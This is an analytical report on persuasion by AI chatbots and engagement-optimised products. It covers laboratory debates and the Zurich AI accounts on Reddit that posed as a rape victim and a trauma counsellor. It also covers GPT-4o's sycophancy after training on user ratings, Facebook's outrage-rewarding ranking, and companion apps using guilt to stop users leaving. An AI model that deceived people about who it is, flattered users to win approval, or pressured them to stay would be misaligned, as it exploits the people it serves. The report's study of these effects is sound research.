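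Claude persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did, but mostly it got donors to give more. Participants also rated it as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to. This is a little surprising, since we might expect canvassers to do better on warmth even if they had fewer facts. The donations came from a £1 bonus that participants had only just received, which made it easy to be generous.

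The researchers didn't test a slowed AI on donations, so we don't know whether speed explains this result too. When they offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how well AI persuades people outside surveys. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

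*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a method that used best-of-n selection. For each post, language models wrote 16 replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament to choose one. In one version, an AI first inferred the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their previous activity. In another, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

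| Replies | Share earning a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human replies | 2.7% | – | – |

The percentiles compare the AI with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

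This ranking is impressive, but the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers assigned posts at random to the three versions of the AI, whereas people chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The AI accounts submitted the best of 16 drafts, while many human comments are probably quick remarks. The analysis also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. Even if the ranking is accurate, about one expert in fifty did better than the personalised AI, so it wasn't superhuman by the definition used here.

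The version trained on successful comments was the only one that learned from measured changes of view, and it did worst. The training may not be the reason, because this version used only GPT-4o while the others drew on three models. But the result fits the finding in Britain that imitating successful conversations adds very little.

The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). People may have given its comments more weight because they believed the writer had lived through the events. The published results don't separate these comments from the rest, so they don't show how much of the AI's success came from invented experience.

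The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the question was important enough to justify doing so, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

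Others disagreed. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people suspected they were arguing with bots. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that participants have to know about a study's risks even when they are low. The ethics committee had warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media, but its recommendations weren't binding. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers eventually decided not to publish, and that the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

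One less intrusive method is to test models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, as OpenAI has done. This deceives nobody on the forum, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The researchers could at least have asked the moderators for permission, which weakens the defence that disclosure would have ruined the study. The moderators would probably have refused, but that isn't a good reason not to ask.

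### Whether this is superhuman

In March 2026, before publishing the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg previewed a series of contests between AI and people in a talk subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion" (Hackenburg, 2026, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*). Whether "superhuman" is accurate depends on the task and on whether speed counts as part of the skill.

One argument for calling the AI superhuman is that it beat every group of people in these experiments at the same task, including world champions who had chosen the issues, had time to prepare and stood to win money. Its speed is a legitimate advantage. Chess programs beat people largely by examining far more positions, and we call them superhuman without requiring them to play at human speed. For someone deciding whether to hire canvassers or use a chatbot, it makes no difference whether the chatbot wins through insight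 or fast typing. People can't reach that speed by practising, so the advantage is likely to last.

However, these people may not have been the best in the world at this task. Debaters usually speak to judges, and canvassers usually work in person. Nobody tested top salespeople, negotiators or politicians. The website also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept out AI-written messages, but they also ruled out the prepared text a professional would use in real life. A campaigner with a library of prepared answers could send 300 words in a few seconds and tailor the first sentence. Since the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the AI lost its speed, prepared text might remove much of that lead too.

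It seems fair to call the AI superhuman at persuading strangers about policy in live text conversations, at least when the human persuaders have to type every reply from scratch. This result is narrow, and it provides little support for the idea that AI has found methods people lack, because the AI won by giving listeners a lot of relevant information quickly, which debaters already try to do.

The trials also provide little evidence of what optimisation can do, because companies had trained these models for general use and not on measured changes of belief. Optimisation played a small part, since the researchers chose the models' instructions from strategies that had worked in earlier experiments. But no one tested a reward model like the one in the earlier British experiments against the debaters. If an AI trained that way beat coached experts while writing at their speed and length, that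 would be much better evidence of a skill that people don't have.

### Small stakes, text and paid readers

Few people have strong feelings about all ten policies in these experiments, and a £1 donation costs very little. If people were choosing a president or giving away a month's wages, they might resist both AI and human persuaders more, and the gap between the two could shrink. In the quiz, people lost money when they accepted a wrong answer, and Claude still misled them more often than human persuaders did. This is some evidence that the gap persists when people have money at stake, but those losses were also small.

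The restriction to text matters more, because it greatly widens the gap in speed. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds it took a debater to type 54 words, they could have said about 240, close to the AI's 294. A talking AI would also have to slow down to a pace people could follow, so most of its advantage in volume would disappear. People could also use their voice, face and reputation, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video made political messages little more persuasive.

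Paying the participants also matters, even though human and AI persuaders faced the same kind of audience. A 294-word message takes over a minute to read, and paid participants have a reason to finish it. A voter who gets several such messages by text may stop after the first, whereas a canvasser's 54-word reply takes less patience. The AI's lead could therefore be much smaller among people who are free to ignore its messages.

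## What optimisation has produced in deployed products

People aren't paid to use feeds or chatbots, so the companies behind these products watch closely for signs that users are losing interest. They can run their optimisers on millions of users, a scale no laboratory can match. Outsiders see little of this and depend on leaks, audits and the companies' own accounts. The cases differ in how directly the product was tuned on measured responses, from ChatGPT, where users' ratings were one of several training signals, to a companion app that picks each reply by how likely it is to keep the user talking.

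### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the model praised everything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

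OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For example, an honest answer might score 8 on the other signals and 5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 on both. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 9 to 8.4. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 11.2 to 11, even though it scores lower on the other signals.

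OpenAI thinks something like this happened, and that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past chats. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

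The update scored well on OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch and decided to trust the users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that this version, called HH internally, stood out from several candidates partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. Measured responses therefore shaped the model both in training and when the company chose which version to release.

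OpenAI didn't intend any of this, but sycophancy wasn't a counterintuitive strategy for a model to learn. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it.

OpenAI went back to a version called GG, which dated from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes GG. So people had been using a milder but still sycophantic version for a month without a comparable outcry. GG also came out before the update that added the new ratings signal, so that signal can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. GG may be the March 2025 version of GPT-4o that was much more persuasive than its predecessor in the British experiments, though nobody has shown that flattery was the reason.

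Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have crises while using it anyway, and the count doesn't show how many crises the chatbot caused or made worse.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Some of those users protested.

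OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes advertising in ChatGPT. Wanting more users and advertising revenue gives a company a reason to release whichever version people return to, but it isn't evidence that the company trains the model on return visits.

Flattery also occurs outside OpenAI's models. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. These figures don't show whether training on users' approval caused the behaviour.

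### Outrage in feeds

A feed selects posts rather than writing them, and predicted reactions can largely determine which ones it shows. In late 2017, when engagement was falling, Facebook devised a new ranking score called "meaningful social interactions". According to the CNN Business article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the score gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of the relationship between the people involved. The company built the first version in just over a month. The stated aim was to encourage contact between friends and family.

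Suppose a post earns 1 point for each like and 10 for each comment. A holiday photo with 100 likes and 2 comments scores 120, while a post that starts an argument and gets 20 likes and 30 angry comments scores 320. Angry comments count as much as friendly ones unless someone designs the score to treat them differently.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to provoke outrage. Staff warned that the new ranking was making the platform an angrier place, and wrote in one internal document that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares" (Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity*, 2021, quoting the Wall Street Journal). The researchers reported in 2019 that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had complained that the new ranking forced them to "skew negative"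 (Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*). The Journal made these findings public in 2021.

Publishers did much of the optimising themselves. They tried different posts, saw which ones spread and wrote more like them. They already used outrage, and the new score made it more effective. An optimiser can therefore change what people read without inventing new techniques, by giving more reach to writers who are willing to use the ones that score well.

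Facebook seems not to have wanted this result. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that the company had researched the change and tested several versions, and that it was no "sea change" because the ranking already counted likes, comments and shares (KEYT). The company also argued that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades (Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). That is true, but it doesn't rebut the narrower charge that the change rewarded angrier posts. The internal research is good evidence of how publishers responded but weaker evidence of how much anger the change added, because the research made public includes no randomised comparison of the old and new rankings.

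*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made a cleaner comparison, using 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

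The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the latest ones overall, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Ranking can therefore keep people on a site longer while showing them political tweets they say they want less.

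Unusually, Milli and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance. They were mostly right that the ranking would favour emotional, partisan and hostile tweets and make people think worse of the other side. Their one clear mistake was to expect readers to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform wanting people to return would try to please them. Readers felt more of every emotion the study measured, including happiness and anger. Outrage doesn't meet this report's definition of a counterintuitive strategy, because informed people predicted it.

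Milli and colleagues also reordered the same tweets by what each person said they wanted. This reduced anger, but it mainly removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, but the result suggests that ranking by what people say they want can also have side effects.

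### Clicks on advertisements

Meta's model for writing ads goes further, because clicks shaped the wording itself. In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, about 35,000 advertisers used about 640,000 ad versions. Click rates rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, the 6.7% relative gain reported earlier. The standard error of that gain implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

The reward model behind this gain was surprisingly inaccurate. When it compared two versions of an ad that it hadn't trained on, it picked the one with the higher click rate about 57% of the time. If scores and click rates are both normally distributed, that is a correlation of about 0.22, almost the same as the imaginary copywriter's in the earlier budget example. The reward model's real accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because some ads had only about 2,000 views, and their recorded click rates were partly luck. Still,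 a reward model this weak can apparently improve a model's writing if it can score millions of drafts.

Training for too long raised the score but made the text repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers detected this with a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human comparisons. They chose a version from before the text got worse.

Advertisers also had to approve every text. Those using the new model created 18.5% more versions of their ads but did not create more ads. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from rather than from better writing.

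The model was optimised for clicks, so the increase was unsurprising. It was compared with another model, not with copywriters, and clicks alone can't show whether the new ads were more informative or more manipulative. The reward model was trained in a single round on human-written ads, so it had little basis for giving high scores to formats that no advertiser had tried. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a system learning from its own live results might discover such formats.

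### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, trained reward models on users' behaviour. The company then used the models to choose each reply from four candidates, a technique called best-of-n selection.

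In a 30-day trial, the researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Other versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the replies that kept people talking longest weren't the ones that brought the most people back a month later. A company that tuned only for conversation length would have missed most of the possible gain in retention.

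The results also fit the selection formula. Going from four candidates to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. The second increase was 2.0 times the first, and the formula predicts 1.9 times.

Chai wanted longer conversations, and Irvine and colleagues take them as a sign that users are enjoying themselves. The paper doesn't examine how the winning replies lengthened conversations. Those replies may simply have been funnier or more coherent, which wouldn't have been hard to achieve with a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021.

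*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short chats across six apps and ended each one with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or another manipulative tactic to delay the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used these tactics.

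In a second study, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a third, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the studies:

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
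|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer. They stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves, and many were just being polite. Of those whose later messages the researchers read, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. This undermines Chai's assumption that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves.

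The apps' replies to goodbyes don't look carefully optimised. The two most common tactics were the least effective at keeping people from leaving, while the most effective one made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. If the replies had been optimised on real users' responses, the apps should have used "one more thing" nearly every time and dropped the begging, which did little to keep people and made them want to quit.

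De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimisation, developers' instructions or something else. They might have come from fiction. Chai trained its 2023 chatbot on novels, where people often beg each other not to leave, and some apps let users write the characters. Chai, the app with a published record of tuning for engagement, had the lowest rate of these tactics among the five apps, though its system may have changed in the two years between the studies.

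### Where safety frameworks draw the line

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold for this category exploratory, and tests models on people to measure how well they manipulate and how often they try.

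Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) classifies manipulation, like weapons and cyberattacks, as a form of misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model. It also introduces a lower warning level for significant but less severe risks, which covers weapons and a model's own misbehaviour but not manipulation.

None of the products described here would obviously trigger such a rule. Nobody misused GPT-4o to make it flatter people, and Facebook's ranking did what its score rewarded. Google says that other policies cover less severe risks, so this isn't necessarily a gap in its protections. But a framework designed to stop bad actors from using dangerous abilities could easily miss a product that gradually becomes more manipulative because of the company's own metric. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode suits these cases better. It promised to treat problems with a model's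 behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

### Strategies nobody has noticed

These cases show that optimising for simple metrics can produce influence that a company didn't intend. They are much weaker evidence that it produces strange or superhuman methods. Courtiers flattered kings and newspapers sold outrage long before anyone could count clicks, and delaying a goodbye with one more remark is also a familiar tactic. The systems were compared only with other machines or with no ranking at all. Meta tested its model against another model, Chai against its own chatbot and OpenAI against other versions of GPT-4o. Nobody tested whether a skilled person could write angrier posts or keep someone from leaving a conversation for longer.

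One reply is that these are just the strategies people have caught. Auditors find the methods they look for and users complain about the ones they can see, so a list of known cases will consist mostly of familiar, clumsy methods and would leave out subtler ones that nobody has noticed.

Two of the cases give this point some support. HH flattered people so heavily that it lasted only a few days, whereas the milder GG had been in use for a month and then became the default again. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they didn't seem to mind, and it made them no more likely to want to quit. An optimiser that loses points when users complain or leave will tend to keep tactics like mild flattery and the "one more thing" reply, and drop the clumsy ones.

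However, the argument isn't evidence by itself, because it would sound just as convincing if there were no hidden strategies. Both examples are also mild forms of familiar tactics, not methods nobody would have thought of. And an optimiser keeps a strategy only if it changes what users do, so even a strategy they don't notice should leave traces in the company's records, even if nobody has looked.

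The search in most of these products was also shallow. Chai chose between four replies, and Meta's ad model learned from one round of old data. An undiscovered strategy is most likely to be found in large feeds, which have had years of constant testing on huge audiences, but outsiders know least about these systems. Researchers who noticed a shift in favour of Republican groups on Facebook in late 2018 said they couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm (Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

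With a company's cooperation, researchers could test the idea directly:

1. Randomly assign users to versions of the product from before and after a period of optimisation. Record how often they return and survey their opinions for several months. The surveys matter because a change in beliefs could be a side effect that the company never measured, as in trevor's example of the tweet about feeds.
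2. Have people who don't know which version produced which messages label them for known tactics and for ordinary qualities such as length and relevance. Then estimate how much of the difference in users' behaviour these labels explain.
3. Do the same with human-written messages that won ordinary split tests. Some of the difference will always be left over. Most of the variation between Hewitt and colleagues' campaign ads went unexplained, and nobody concluded that the ads contained secret techniques.
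4. If the optimised messages leave more unexplained, give the most successful of them the blind expert ranking described earlier. Then change one thing at a time in the winners and test each new version on new people.

A message that used a hidden strategy would succeed even though the labels couldn't explain why and experts ranked it low, and it would stop succeeding when the researchers removed a particular feature. If known tactics and ordinary quality explained the success of the optimised messages as well as that of the human ones, there would be little reason to think that product used hidden strategies.

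Outsiders lack access to the data and users needed to detect small changes in how many people return to a product. If half of a product's users normally return the next day, detecting a change of half a percentage point takes about 160,000 people per group. A platform with 100 million daily users could run that comparison on about 0.3% of them. Outsiders who paid each participant $3, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their chat experiment, would spend nearly $1 million, and they would still need a copy of the company's system to test.

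## Whether the effects appear outside experiments

Meta has given outsiders that kind of access at least once. Around the 2020 American presidential election, 17 academics worked with the company's researchers to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw, then surveyed their opinions. Meta couldn't block the results, but it helped to shape the questions, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The participants weren't typical, since only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

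### Changing the feed

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But three months with the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political knowledge, whether they voted, or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other). Removing reshared posts didn't detectably change opinions either.

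In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, reducing these posts from 54% of the feed to 36%. They found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed every political ad from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. This made no detectable difference to what people knew, whether they voted or how they felt about the candidates. Opposing ads cancelling out can't explain this, because people mostly saw ads from their own party and the result held for Democrats and Republicans separately. However, Allcott and colleagues found that 46% of the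 presidential ads asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

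In the other experiment, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded, so they didn't need X's cooperation (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down for some people and added more of them for others. After a week, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

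| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded posts, Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| No political ads, Facebook and Instagram (Allcott and colleagues) | 62,831 | 6 weeks | None detected |
| Ranking switched on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
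| Ranking switched off, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer to the other party |
| More hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 points colder |

### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues think the Meta studies found no effect partly because they turned off the ranked feed for people it had already influenced. On X, the ranked feed led some people to follow conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after the ranking is off. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the share of people following a conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed may already have differed from everyone else.

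The experiments also measured different outcomes. Switching on X's ranking changed opinions about current events but not affective polarisation or party loyalty, which are harder to change in a few weeks. Nyhan and colleagues measured several attitudes that are similarly hard to change.

Changing a feed should also have more effect when the feed is more political and the change is more precise. Political posts made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw, compared with 32% for the X users in Piccardi and colleagues' study, who needed some politics in their feeds to qualify. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including non-political ones, whereas the browser extension used on X removed about 91% of the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed unchanged.

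The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Piccardi and colleagues compare their effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which would make it about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Their 95% interval for the effect of reducing hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. They also surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

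The results from X matter for optimisation because the ranking that changed people's opinions also made them use the site more, though it isn't clear that one effect caused the other. Conservative posts rose only from about 15% to 17% of the feed, while posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from ranking for engagement and how much from the owner's preferences. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and that removing them didn't measurably reduce use of the site. If that holds more widely, a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing many users.

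### How much a null result rules out

Cunningham (2023) calculates that the Meta feed experiments rule out effects on affective polarisation above about 0.03 standard deviations. This limit is small compared with the 1.1 standard deviations by which affective polarisation grew in the United States over 40 years, but it covers only the effect of changing individual participants' feeds for an average of about six weeks before they answered the survey. Participants' friends and family kept their usual feeds, and Facebook had already cut back on partisan content.

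Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, so a measured effect just below the limit would mean a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. If polarisation grew steadily, about half of the rise of 1.1 standard deviations came after social media appeared. The experiments therefore can't rule out that social media caused all the growth since then. Cunningham doubts it did, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media, it grew fastest among the people least likely to be online, and many other countries show no similar trend.

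An effect too small to detect can also be worth paying for. A Cato Institute research brief on the advertising study reports that $1,000 of extra spending won at most 30 net votes, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 for television. So even with more than 60,000 people, the experiment couldn't rule out that the ads were useless or that they were five times as cost-effective as television.

### The dispute over chatbots

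For chatbots that argue about politics, the evidence from outside the laboratory is much less direct. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that laboratory results have not carried over. AI has beaten expert human persuaders in experiments, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use it, so Tadepalli expects its effects to be visible by now. But Tadepalli found almost no sign of them in elections, foreign influence operations or social media.

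Writing for Forethought, Linch reaches a similar but more cautious view. Linch estimates that AI falls between the median human and the median professional, giving more weight to its apparent lack of influence in the world than to its wins in "quite contrived set-ups". The estimate is consistent with those wins because Linch counts getting attention as part of persuasion. By that standard, a salesperson with a good pitch who can't get a meeting is still a bad salesperson.

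Linch judges real-world influence largely by overall impression, which is the weak point of the argument because that impression would be much the same if AI influence were common but subtle. Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what AI can do, since they follow ethics rules that a malicious persuader would ignore. On this view, the AI accounts that posed as trauma victims on Reddit are closer to real misuse than a polite conversation with a paid participant is.

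Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI is persuasive but calls this the "easy" part, and says it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would save campaigns between a quarter and about half of the cost, which is much less than one might expect given that AI can write the arguments for almost nothing.

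### Few people reply

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters the group had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Tadepalli cites another campaign with a reply rate of 1.7%.

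Companies that sell these chatbots give higher figures. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts (WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). But the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. This rate may be lower because the company texted people several times or didn't count every reply as a conversation. All of these figures come from people who ran or sold the chatbots, and a reply could be a request to stop.

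Suppose a full conversation changes 5 votes in 100, which would be a very good result. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation, the chatbot would have changed 500 votes. If only 10% to 20% did, it would have changed 50 to 100. The liberal candidate won easily, so neither number would have been enough to affect the result.

A low reply rate also makes the number of replies worth optimising. Doubling the number of people who talk wins as many votes as doubling the effect of each conversation, and a 1% reply rate leaves far more room for improvement than arguments that already beat champion debaters. Replies are also easy to count. Meta's optimised emails show that repeated testing can get many more people to open a message, although a voter who opens a text may still not want to start a conversation.

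### Rivals and fading effects

Rival campaigns can use the same tools. If they reached equally many people with equally good chatbots, much of the effect on the election result would cancel out, even if many individuals changed their minds. So a normal-looking result doesn't show that nobody was persuaded. Competition protects people less when one side controls the channel, for example because it owns the platform or is a government that bans its opponents' chatbots.

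Most effects also fade, and in the British trials well under half of the effect remained after a month. Some last longer. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, cited by Linch, talking with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

A campaign can deal with fading effects by contacting people just before they vote. A feed can solve the problem more easily by changing what people see next. Someone who follows an activist after seeing one post will get more of that activist's posts every week, so the influence can continue even if the first post's effect fades. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who hadn't switched.

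### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. Yet Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli argues that effective AI ads should have caused a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed, but polls in key races instead underestimated Democrats by about four points.

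This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the polls would already have reflected any voters the ads persuaded earlier in the campaign. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads.

The likely effect is also too small to detect this way. Television ads gain an estimated 6 votes per $1,000, so $187 million of ordinary ads would gain about 1.1 million votes. If AI made the ads 50% more effective, they would gain about 560,000 more. In an election with 100 million voters, that is roughly half a percentage point, which a four-point polling error could easily hide.

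The spending is also weak evidence of optimisation, because an ad counts as AI-generated if AI made some of its pictures, voices or words, even if nobody tested it on anyone. Some Republican campaigns have used a system closer to those trained on simulated audiences. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes their use of Aaru, a company that builds groups of simulated voters and predicts how they would respond to an ad. This shows that campaigns use the system, but not that it works. If it did work, voters would see only a slightly better ad, with no sign that a machine had chosen it.

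Chatbots were still a small part of these elections. Convos, which supplied the one in Wisconsin, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half that number by the summer, according to WNYC. A Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used AI to text voters told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Organisations often take years to learn to use a new technology well, so disappointing early results are weak evidence about how later attempts will go.

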